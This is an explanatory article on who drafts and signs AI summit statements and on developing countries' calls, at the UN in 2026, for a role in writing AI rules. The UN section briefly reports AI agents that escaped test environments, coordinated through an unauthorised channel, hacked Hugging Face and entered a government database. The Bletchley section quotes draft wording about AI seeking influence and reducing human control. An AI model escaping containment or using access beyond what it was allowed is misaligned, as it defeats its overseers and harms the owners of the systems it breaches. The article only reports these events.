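# Who drafts and who signs international AI safety summit statements, and why developing countries ask for a place in the drafting

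## How summit statements on AI are drafted and signed

A summit statement is a joint text that governments issue at or after an international meeting. Hosts may call it a communiqué, declaration, statement or call, but the name has no legal effect. None of the statements on artificial intelligence that governments have issued at summits since 2023 is legally binding, yet officials still spend days and nights on the wording. Developing countries are often invited to attend or sign, and they have been asking to join the drafting, while the wording can still change.

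The best-known of these statements come from a series of summits that the United Kingdom began at Bletchley Park in 2023.

| Place | Date |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 |
| Seoul, South Korea | May 2024 |
| Paris, France | February 2025 |
| New Delhi, India | February 2026 |
| Geneva, Switzerland (planned) | 21–22 June 2027 |
| United Arab Emirates (planned) | 2028 |

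The Geneva dates are firm, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The last row, for the 2028 summit, is less certain. Swissinfo reported that Guy Parmelin of the Swiss government named the Emirates as the host while speaking in New Delhi, but a month later *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) described the Emirati plan as unconfirmed. Such uncertainty is normal because the series has no secretariat, coordinating body or governing framework.

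That leaves many decisions to the host. The host has typically chosen whom to invite and set the agenda, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo with thirty authors from universities, institutes and one AI company.

The subject of the meeting affects the guest list too. The first summit dealt with frontier AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the British government's definition of this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Velasco and colleagues prefer the term "advanced AI" and include specialised systems. Few countries build frontier systems, so a summit about them has a much shorter natural guest list than a summit on AI in general.

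"Developing countries" here means low- and middle-income countries. Many writers instead use "Global South" or "Global Majority", which refer to overlapping but different groups of countries. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines the Global Majority by region, socioeconomic marginalisation and the racialisation of its communities. This definition includes Chile, which the World Bank classes as high-income.

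### Why governments fight over words that bind nobody

The text of one summit determines what officials prepare for the next. At Seoul, governments got AI companies to promise to present risk management frameworks in Paris nine months later. Velasco and colleagues add that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the summits.

Diplomats also reuse wording that governments have already accepted, because it is the easiest place to start. In 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large advanced and emerging economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Through the G20, China, India and Indonesia welcomed principles that began in the OECD, although they are not members of it. The South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025) reports that 75% of the members surveyed picked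 these principles as a milestone, and two members said the principles had influenced national policies.

Governments can still reject wording they accepted earlier. Firstpost reported that Russia and China accepted two paragraphs on the war in Ukraine in the G20's 2022 Bali declaration but backed away from them a year later, leaving India, the next host, struggling to find a text that both they and the West could accept.

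Summits can also lead to new institutions. The Financial Stability Board, through which financial regulators coordinate, came out of the G20's response to the 2008 crisis. In a smaller example from the AI summits, the countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). No government had a legal duty to produce the report, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that a draft led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was out by the Seoul summit six months later.

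Many other promises are never kept. In the South African survey, 35% of G20 members said the group had not been effective in implementing its earlier commitments, and Hickok and colleagues find no mechanism for tracking commitments made at the AI summits from year to year. Some G20 members reply that they reach consensus because the commitments are not binding, so they warn against stricter monitoring. Both the criticism and the reply seem right. Negotiators can't know in advance which sentences later drafters will reuse, so it makes sense to contest even some that will turn out not to matter.

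### The production of a text, step by step

The AI summit series has no written framework for negotiating a statement. Negotiations at the G20 and the United Nations are better documented, and the usual sequence begins with a draft from the host and ends with late endorsements. The host of an AI summit can combine or skip steps.

The convening government normally writes the first version, called the host draft. This gives it a large advantage, because the draft fixes the headings and the length. When Argentina hosted the G20 in 2018, it wrote a text of as few as three pages in the hope of avoiding another failed summit, according to Caixin Global's *G-20 Is Working on an Endangered Species* (2018). The previous year's text had run to fifteen pages plus supporting documents. A host can keep a topic out by omitting it from the draft, and any other government that wants it included then has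 to ask for it, find allies, and persuade the rest to make room.

Next, the host sends the draft to the invited governments, whose ministries read it and send comments. Uninvited governments have no right to see it. UN procedure provides for drafts in all the organization's official languages and allows English-only drafts only in extraordinary circumstances. Without a translation, a small ministry that works in French or Arabic will find it harder to respond when time is short.

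If a government's comments reject a phrase or propose another, the drafters put square brackets around the disputed words, often leaving the rival versions side by side. The brackets show where governments disagree. Negotiators then trade, conceding some disputed phrases to get the wording they want in others. Text outside the brackets counts as settled, and a delegation that wants to reopen it late will have to explain why it did not object earlier.

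Sherpas, the personal representatives who prepare a summit for a head of state or government, negotiate the text. In 2018 their final round was usually allotted two days, and Argentina gave them three or four. Fabricius (2025) reported in *G20 sherpas reach agreement on a Leaders’ Declaration ahead of Johannesburg Summit* that in November 2025, when South Africa was the host, the G20 sherpas negotiated for over five days and through a last night before agreeing on a declaration at 8.30 on a Friday morning. One negotiator told the Daily Maverick that on gender they had spent too much of the time preventing retreats from older language. The United States boycotted the summit and took no part in the agreement, and the drafters adjusted the declaration's title and first line because one member was missing.

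Sometimes the sherpas fail to agree on a text, and the host can then issue a chair's summary, which needs nobody else's consent. The G20 finance ministers ended up with one in October 2025, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2025), which monitors the World Bank and the IMF. A chair's summary can also accompany an agreed text. At Bletchley Park, the British hosts published a declaration that the attending countries had agreed and, separately, in their own capacity as chair, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The two documents carry quite different weight, although they look alike on a government website.

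To close a text without another meeting, a chair can use the silence procedure: the draft passes unless someone objects by a deadline. The UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), written when the pandemic had stopped meetings in person, sets the mechanics out:

- The Assembly's president sends the draft to all member states with an exact time for objections, at least 72 hours away.
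- A state that objects does so by letter or diplomatic note. If none does, the president confirms adoption.
- If a state breaks the silence, the president can send the draft and the objections back to the sponsors or to a facilitator for more talks. A revised draft then goes through another round of silence.
- After adoption, states other than the co-sponsors may put an explanation of their position on record.

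Under a silence procedure, a delegation that objects to a draft must say so before the deadline. One that says nothing because it is undecided, understaffed or waiting for instructions from its capital counts as agreeing. In July 2018, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the two diplomats steering a UN text on the Economic and Social Council circulated a final draft that they called their "last attempt" to bridge the differences. They sent it on Friday the 6th and gave delegations until 5 p.m. on Tuesday the 10th to object, so a weekend took up half of the time.

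Adoption, when ministers or leaders approve the text at the summit, is mostly a formality by then, but it can still fail. At the 2018 G7 summit, the United States first signed off on the text, but the meeting ended without a joint statement, according to Quartz's *The G20 communique’s most jarring sections, courtesy Trump*.

Some texts stay open for endorsement after they are published. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an AI initiative that had 47 endorsing states in 2023 and 58 by the end of 2024. The eleven states that joined later endorsed a text that was already public. Endorsement, which means adding a country's name to a text, is separate from drafting, which means taking part in writing or amending the text before the wording is settled.

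Countries can also help draft an agreement without signing it. Okolo and Raji point out that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating and drafting the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but that none of the five had signed it by July 2025. The convention is a binding treaty, so signing it is a greater commitment than signing a summit statement. Even so, a list of signatories is poor evidence of who wrote a document. Okolo and Raji object to inviting developing countries to sign agreements "after they have been drafted", and want these countries to have a significant role in originating them.

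### Five degrees of participation

Velasco and colleagues describe involvement in a summit as a range, from attending and observing to directly negotiating and endorsing the final text. It helps to distinguish five positions on that range.

- A government can be absent, because the host did not invite it or because it stayed away, as the United States did from Johannesburg. An uninvited government normally reads the statement when the public does.
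- It can attend. It gets a seat, a speaking slot and perhaps a place in the photograph, while the wording may already be closed.
- It can be consulted: the host asks for its views and alone decides what to do with them.
- It can draft. Its officials see the text while the brackets are open, propose words, and learn what others have proposed.
- It can join the leaders' inner session. On the second day at Bletchley Park a smaller group of governments met with AI companies and produced a separate statement on testing new models, which the UK government (2023) published.

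Countries that the G20 presidency invites as guests generally sit in the working groups too, so some of them come close to drafting. Members agreed in 2010 to invite no more than five guests a year, including at least two African countries, but have not kept to the limit consistently. When asked in 2025, a quarter of the members said the G20's representation needs improvement, compared with 57% of the guests (four of the seven that answered).

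The influence of those who are only consulted is the hardest to judge from outside. For the 2027 summit, Switzerland has announced preparatory events open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. ICT4Peace (2026), which the Swiss government had invited to help with the preparations, ran a roundtable and an online call for input and handed over its report on 13 April 2026. Nobody outside the host's team can yet say how much of the report will reach a draft. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" at the earlier summits, where civil society groups were increasingly invited to speak but remained excluded from setting the agenda and making decisions. They are writing about campaigners and academics, but a government can also be invited to speak and have no part in those decisions.

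The five positions also don't form a strict hierarchy. A government can send comments without attending the meeting, and a leader's seat in the inner session doesn't prove that the country's officials wrote any of the wider declaration.

### A closed text, 48 hours before signing

Marenza is an invented middle-income country of twenty million people. One official in its foreign ministry follows AI, alongside telecoms and postal treaties. At nine on Monday, the host of an AI summit sends her the statement that ministers will sign at nine on Wednesday, with a note that the text is closed to changes. It does not include a sentence her government had wanted on shared access to computing power for countries without their own large data centres.

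A delegate who first sees the draft at this late stage cannot add a sentence, because the host would have to reopen the text for everyone and other governments would propose their own additions. The headings and follow-up arrangements are also fixed. She can't see which phrases were bracketed as disputed a week earlier, so she doesn't know whether someone proposed her sentence and was refused or no one raised it. Under the UN's silence rules, she would have had at least one more day and a formal way to object.

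Marenza's main remaining choice is whether to sign, decline, or endorse the statement later if the list stays open. The official can report a plain mistake, such as a mistranslation, and the host will probably fix it. Marenza can also sign and complain publicly. According to the United Nations, Brazil's representative voted for a UN text on missing people but said on the record that the negotiation had not been inclusive enough. The UN has a set procedure for such remarks. At an AI summit, the minister would have to make them in her speech or a press release, and the statement itself would not record them.

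She could threaten to withhold the signature, but the effect depends on how the host plans to adopt the text. If adoption requires consensus, one refusal can block it, at least in principle. If the host simply publishes the text with a list of supporters, a refusal only removes one name. France published the Paris statement without the support of the United States and the United Kingdom, so a host is unlikely to stop for Marenza alone. Ten countries objecting to the same missing sentence would be harder to ignore, but 48 hours is very little time to find the other nine. She would do better to write to the next host now, before drafting starts.

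## What developing countries asked for at the United Nations in September 2026

In September 2026, real governments made much the same complaint as the invented Marenza during the high-level week of the UN General Assembly in New York, when presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers give their countries' main speeches of the year. Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, chaired the debate and said in closing that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). There were 194 speeches, so about two thirds mentioned AI. The figure counts mentions regardless of position, so it includes both a president who opposes new rules and a prime minister who wants every state to help write them.

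Delegates had two recent incidents in mind. In July a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) broke out of OpenAI's testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), which recounts both incidents, adds that calls to slow frontier AI development were growing, some from inside the industry. Finland and Norway had also just launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

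### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France, as president of the Security Council that month, convened ministers on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". The Council had discussed AI before, first in July 2023 under a British presidency and again in December 2024 under an American one, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The French meeting was its first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. It was a briefing, so members heard and replied to speakers but had no joint text to negotiate.

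Four outsiders spoke: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Somebody will have to draft the kinds of rules they proposed. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

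Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) also quotes Altman as saying that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted democratic processes, and governments accountable to their people, to produce the standards, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. Some UN members would not meet that standard of democratic accountability.

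The Council's five permanent members disagreed about whether governments should write rules for AI and, if so, where. The United States rejected global rules altogether. France urged countries to write them together within the UN, while Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls and said that international dialogue must rest on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Britain intends to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but most developing countries are not G20 members. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology and said AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化*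 (2026). He was complaining about technology blocs rather than about who drafts statements, and China builds frontier models itself.

Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo held two of the Council's fifteen seats in 2026, so their ministers could answer the company heads directly. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, said developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms that they did not adequately participate in shaping". Barbados, Belize and Bangladesh had no seat and made their case in the Assembly.

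### Who asked to draft, and who asked for something else

Governments made several different requests in their speeches, and a host could grant some while refusing others. The table sorts ten governments by what they emphasised. Nine of the positions come from *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), and Brazil's comes from *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Xinhua, 2026).

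| Government | What its speakers asked for | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape | A part in writing the rules |
| South Africa | An African stake in the rules; more processing of African minerals in Africa | A part in writing the rules; development |
| DR Congo | A part in shaping norms; a fund to build capacity | A part in writing the rules; money |
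| Pakistan | Open forums under the UN; no gatekeeping | A part in writing the rules; access |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills, affordable access | Access |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | A treaty |
| Brazil | Regulation of large technology companies, without bypassing the UN | Regulation |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models and strategies | National control |
| Nigeria | Less fear and more attention to AI's uses | A change of emphasis |
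| Argentina | No regulation before harm appears | No new rules |

Only the first four clearly asked for a part in making rules, and even they mostly spoke of "shaping" them, which could mean drafting them or only being consulted. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, came closest to asking for a place in the drafting when she said AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". States don't have that opportunity when a summit host sends them a text 48 hours before the signing and accepts no changes.

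Türkiye's request implies a role in drafting, since states would have to negotiate a UN convention before they could join it. Bangladesh's request doesn't, because its prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for things that rich countries and companies would have to supply, and they could do so without changing any summit statement.

### Harm that begins in another country

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that "the risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all", and so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports the speech at length.

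If a company in California tests an AI agent that escapes its test environment and reaches a ministry's server on another continent, the government that runs the server has no authority over the company. The government cannot inspect the model or order a halt, and it may not know which system got in. Its AI laws, however good, apply to what happens on its territory after the damage has begun.

Taking part in the drafting would help with part of this. Governments writing a common incident-reporting system, as Bengio and Altman proposed, must decide who receives the reports. If only countries with frontier companies are negotiating, they may agree to share reports among themselves. A Pakistani or Congolese official could ask for a sentence telling developers to alert any affected government within, say, 24 hours. This would be a small concession for the other governments, but those that expect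 to receive the reports anyway are unlikely to think of it.

An alert is only useful, though, if someone at the ministry can understand it and fix the vulnerability. A country needs trained staff, cyber defences and access to models for testing to do that. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Barbados in November that a UN-supported network had set up 27 centres of excellence for AI capacity building across five regions, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. He still thought countries were unequally equipped. A better-worded statement would not change that, and a non-binding statement would not oblige any company to send the alert.

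### Pacing as gatekeeping

Dar also said that Pakistan took the calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that if a few countries set the pace and hold the others back through restrictions, existing divides will widen and the safety agenda can turn into a strategy of "technological exclusion".

Whether he is right depends on how the rule works. Suppose a few governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 100 units of computing power without a licence. The leading companies have already trained models with 90 units, and the best-equipped company in Marenza has used 2. For some years the rule slows only the leaders, and Marenza may catch up a little. Then smaller models prove dangerous too, and the group lowers the limit to 20. The leaders keep the models they have already built, while Marenza's company has to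 apply for a licence to exceed 20 units, from a body on which its government has no seat.

So a slowdown that binds only the leading companies is hardly gatekeeping. The objection is much stronger against licences, export controls and limits on sharing models, because these can stop a latecomer from doing what the leaders have already done. The head of Hugging Face made a similar point to the Council, saying he saw more danger in unequal access to powerful AI, including between powerful states and the rest, than in the technology's power. His company depends on people sharing models widely, so he was also defending its business.

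Dar's fear has a recent precedent. The Biden administration's "diffusion framework" restricted exports of American AI and placed partners such as India in a "second tier", until Donald Trump repealed it. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, recalled this in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. But the precedent also shows that a place in the drafting might achieve little. The framework was an American regulation, so India would have been in the second tier even if it had helped write every summit statement since Bletchley Park.

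Helping to draft a statement can protect a country only from restrictions that governments agree together, or from national ones that they justify by citing a joint text. A delegation might ask for a sentence saying that safety measures must not block peaceful uses. Pakistan's UN ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, made that argument to the Council in November. According to the Turkish report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*, he said that measures taken in the name of security must not cut other countries off from technology and infrastructure, and that all states keep the right to use the technology peacefully. His argument resembles the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which denies most of its members nuclear weapons and recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy. Pakistan never joined the treaty and has built nuclear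 weapons.

Pakistan was worried about a monopoly on AI before the debate on pacing began. In September 2025 its defence minister told the Council that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. By 2026 leading companies were themselves asking for restraint, and a developing country had to consider that safety measures might create such a monopoly.

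The weak point in Dar's position is that he wanted both guardrails and access, and some guardrails work by denying access. A rule that keeps instructions for biological weapons out of AI models has to apply to everyone, including latecomers. If the risks of AI fall on all countries, so does the risk from spreading dangerous systems widely. Somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to restrict, and a seat in the drafting would be worth having for that decision, since a short definition could determine what a whole region may build. To get chips and models, a country would do better with supply contracts, its own computing centres or openly released models than with a drafting seat.

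### Priorities that the first draft leaves out

A government that writes the host draft starts with its own worries, which for a country with frontier companies are likely to be loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Speakers from developing countries raised other subjects in New York. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the Congolese prime minister, connected AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules" and wanted more of the continent's minerals processed there before export. Rahman of Bangladesh did not want "today's digital divide to become tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide".

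A place in the drafting would address this concern more directly than the others, provided that the government gets the draft early. A Congolese negotiator could propose a line on minerals, whereas an official who is only consulted depends on the host to add one.

The sentence would still not provide any money. For example, at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, Guterres said he would urge the General Assembly to create a UN fund for AI, for "skills, data and affordable computing power everywhere". Dawn's *Don't let AI shape humanity's future* reported that Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, called it "crystal clear" that the fund would come, but named no amounts. In November Guterres was still proposing it.

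The International Monetary Fund estimated in July that AI could add about 4 per cent to the economy of sub-Saharan Africa over the next decade under the right circumstances. The World Bank was more optimistic, saying that developing countries could gain a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on gaps in power, connectivity and skills. A summit statement can at best encourage the investors and engineers needed to provide electricity and broadband.

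### Equality of states

Mottley said AI is "a technology that will affect every State", and for her that was enough to give every state a say, regardless of what Barbados would add to a text. On this view, a rule that others wrote is objectionable even if it suits Barbados perfectly. Guterres likewise said developing countries should have an equal voice on AI and on climate. In Geneva he had complained that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures".

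Taken literally, Mottley's principle requires a negotiation open to all 193 UN members. More computing power or money would not answer her objection, and neither would seats for a few developing countries, the remedy hosts find easiest. If Britain invited Barbados into the G20 talks, Belize would still have no say. Lamola's request is easier to satisfy because he asked for a stake for Africa as a whole, which an African delegation could in principle hold.

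Dar also called for universal forums under UN auspices, speaking at a meeting of fifteen members. Shah repeated the call in November, asking that all member states, including developing countries, take part in developing the technologies, according to News' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). Pakistan also works through smaller groups. Dar praised China's initiative for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, of which Pakistan is a founding member.

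### What climate and trade taught them

Several speakers argued from past experience. Wagner said that the technological changes of this century must not "reproduce the economic imbalances of previous decades". John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, looked further back in a speech about historical inequality and reparatory justice, which Hipolito (2026) reports in *Briceño Tells UN "Old Inequalities" Risk Being "Written Into the Code"*. Briceño said that well-governed AI could bring real benefits, such as better public services, but warned that poor governance could "leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere".

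The trade version of the argument is about who earns the money. The DR Congo exports cobalt, which goes into batteries and electronics, and other countries earn more from the finished products than it does from the ore. If rules on AI protect the companies that own the models and ignore the countries that supply the materials, this division of income will continue. A negotiator can point this out, but a country also needs refineries, investors and export contracts to change it.

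Guterres compared AI to climate change, calling the two crises "chapters of the same story, the story of power". The comparison fits in one respect, because a country that contributed little to the problem can suffer badly from it. It is a much less helpful argument for including developing countries in drafting, because they already help draft the UN climate agreements. In those talks, rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer ones, but did not reach that sum until 2022. The poorer countries had got the figure into the text but had no way to make anyone pay on time, and AI summit statements don't provide one either.

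### The governments that want no global rules

Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his speech to the Assembly on 22 September, according to Xinhua. Kratsios repeated this at the Council the next day, arguing that American legislators would regulate for Americans and "you should do the same for your people", according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). (Trump prefers to call AI "superintelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*.) Kratsios accepted international dialogue, but only if it did not "drift towards global governance".

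The United States offers an alternative. In New Delhi, Kratsios had said that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best technology without waiting to become self-sufficient, and that "America wants to help". In June the State Department's Jacob Helberg unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity and recommended "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant contributing to future breakthroughs instead of rebuilding whole supply chains at home, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

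For a government that mainly wants access, this offer may be more useful than a paragraph in a communiqué. Bangladesh asked for affordable technology, which American companies can sell it. The offer does less to protect countries from harm caused by AI developed abroad. Belize's parliament can regulate how Belizeans use AI, but the advice to legislate at home gives it no way to test a model in California before release. A country that buys American technology also depends on the next US administration's policies, as India found with the diffusion framework.

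Some developing countries shared part of Washington's view. Javier Milei, Argentina's president, said that government control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised no pre-emptive regulation, limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, and tax incentives. Delivering the Nigerian president's speech, Vice-President Kashim Shettima said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and strategies.

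These three positions differ. Nigeria and India objected to an emphasis, or to outside control over national choices, and a government with such objections has good reason to join the drafting, where it can strike out phrases it dislikes. Milei objected to the regulation itself, and Argentina comes closest to a developing country that would rather stay out. Staying out would do Argentina little harm as long as the statements bind nobody, and companies may like what Milei promised them. The harm would grow if other countries made a shared testing standard a condition for selling AI in their markets, because companies in Argentina would then have to meet a standard their government had declined to help write.

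## Bletchley Park 2023 and Seoul 2024, where the host chose the guests and fewer leaders agreed more

Barbados, South Africa, the DR Congo and Pakistan, which asked most clearly in 2026 for a part in writing rules on AI, were all absent from the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. None of them signed the statements that governments agreed in Seoul six months later either. Brazil, India, Nigeria and Türkiye went to Bletchley and made other requests in 2026. But Bangladesh and Argentina were absent too and also asked for something else, so being left out does not by itself explain why a government asked for a part in the writing.

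### How Britain chose its guests

Rishi Sunak's government convened the Bletchley Park summit and drew up the guest list. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists as guests "a small number of countries", academics, civil society groups and companies that had already given the subject some thought. When an MP asked about BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company, a minister told Parliament that the event needed a "small but international discussion" among about 100 participants, and that the government had considered national security in deciding whom to invite. The website Parallel Parliament republished the answer.

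*How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, described the team of officials assembling the guests and the agenda as under "enormous time pressure", because the government had taken months to announce even a date and a place.

The limit on numbers kept out rich countries as well as poor ones. By 7 September Britain had invited only six of the European Union's 27 members, according to UKTN (2023), a technology news site citing the publication Sifted. The same six (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) later appeared on the declaration. Sweden and Poland were not among them, though the European Commission attended. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the list of confirmed guests from 31 October, also names the OECD, the Council of Europe and the United Nations, but not the African Union. It lists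 an African human rights commission under academia and civil society. In total, it includes 40 companies and industry groups, and 27 governments besides Britain's.

Ten of the 28 countries that agreed to the declaration were developing countries by the World Bank's income classes at the time: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. Three were African, and Rwanda was the only low-income country. Britain's stated reasons explain why the list was short, but not why Rwanda came and South Africa did not. A list of confirmed guests also doesn't show whether anyone declined.

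Most of the argument at the time was about inviting China. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's party, wrote asking him to reconsider the invitation and work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). The government answered such criticism on 17 October, when the minister Paul Scully said AI was developing too fast to put off an international conversation about its risks, including biological attacks and cyberattacks (Parallel Parliament, *China*, 2023). A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank that had been a guest at the summit, called the invitation politically difficult but correct.

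Others objected to the whole guest list. Progress' *Sunak's AI Safety Summit*, a commentary from the Labour side of British politics, argued that the choice of guests would determine what the world's governments responded to. Researchers also published papers in 2023 arguing for wider inclusion. On 22 November an MP asked the government to publish the invitation and attendance lists. The answer, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), described attendees by category, such as governments, companies and academic experts.

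### Sixteen days from draft to publication

British officials drafted the Bletchley declaration. They sent attendees a draft dated 16 October 2023 and aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, according to Bloomberg, which had seen the document (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). That left attendees nine days, including a weekend, to comment. Britain published the declaration on 1 November, the summit's opening day, so the ministers at Bletchley Park had no wording left to negotiate.

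Nine days is short, but much longer than the 48 hours the official in Marenza had. The European Commission used the time to push for a process of international collaboration on frontier AI, and for an approach that fit the EU's own AI legislation. It is not public whether Kenya, Indonesia or any other developing country proposed wording, but attendees had the draft while Britain could still change it, so their governments had at least a chance to comment.

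The wording did change. Bloomberg quoted enough of the draft for a comparison with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023):

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| How AI is built and used | "must be" safe and responsible | "should be" safe and responsible |
| Source of catastrophic harm | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
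| Loss of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Developers' special responsibility | For "potentially dangerous" capabilities | For "potentially harmful" systems |

Bloomberg quoted the word "dangerous" from several places in the draft, but it does not appear in the final text. The final text also omits the draft's plain description of AI systems that pursue influence of their own, which is close to what worried ministers at the Security Council in 2026. It keeps "catastrophic harm", the phrase Sunak most wanted, with an adverb and a comma added. The edits might have come from one cautious guest, several guests, or British officials who had second thoughts.

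New Zealand and Chile show that the guest list and the declaration's list of countries did not fully match. New Zealand was a confirmed guest on 31 October 2023 but was not named in the declaration the next day. It endorsed the text almost a year later, on 23 October 2024. Chile was named in the declaration although it had not been on the guest list. If Chile joined in the last hours before the declaration, it cannot have helped with the wording, but it may have seen the draft weeks earlier and confirmed late.

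### What 28 countries agreed about inclusion and risk

The declaration contains the word "inclusive" six times and the phrase "developing countries" once. In that sentence, the signatories "welcome" policies that "could help" developing countries build AI capacity and close the development gap. They don't name a sum, a deadline or a government that will provide the help. They give a fuller list of the public goods AI might serve, including food security, health, education and clean energy.

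The countries were more specific about frontier AI, naming cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and disinformation as a risk that frontier systems may amplify. They said that those who develop unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies based on those risks, though they added that the policies may differ with national circumstances.

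The signatories resolved to "broaden" their cooperation on frontier risk "with further countries", which is probably the most useful part of the text for a country that was not at the summit. They did not say which countries, or who would decide. They also promised to maintain an inclusive global dialogue and to meet again in 2024.

Under a British proposal sent out with the draft declaration, each country attending the summit would nominate its own experts to the panel behind the "state of the science" report, a practical advantage that the declaration does not mention. A government that officials left off their hurriedly assembled guest list would therefore have no nominee in the scientific work that later summits drew on.

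Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called the summit a major diplomatic breakthrough, though he granted that the British had not come close to solving every problem. He was president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had itself attended the summit. The praise is fair as far as the signatures go. Sixteen days after the date on his draft, Sunak got the United States, China and 26 other countries to sign the same statement about catastrophic harm, which was easier because the statement committed them to so little.

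### The second day

On 2 November Sunak held a smaller session for the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, plus the European Union. Ten companies also took part: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

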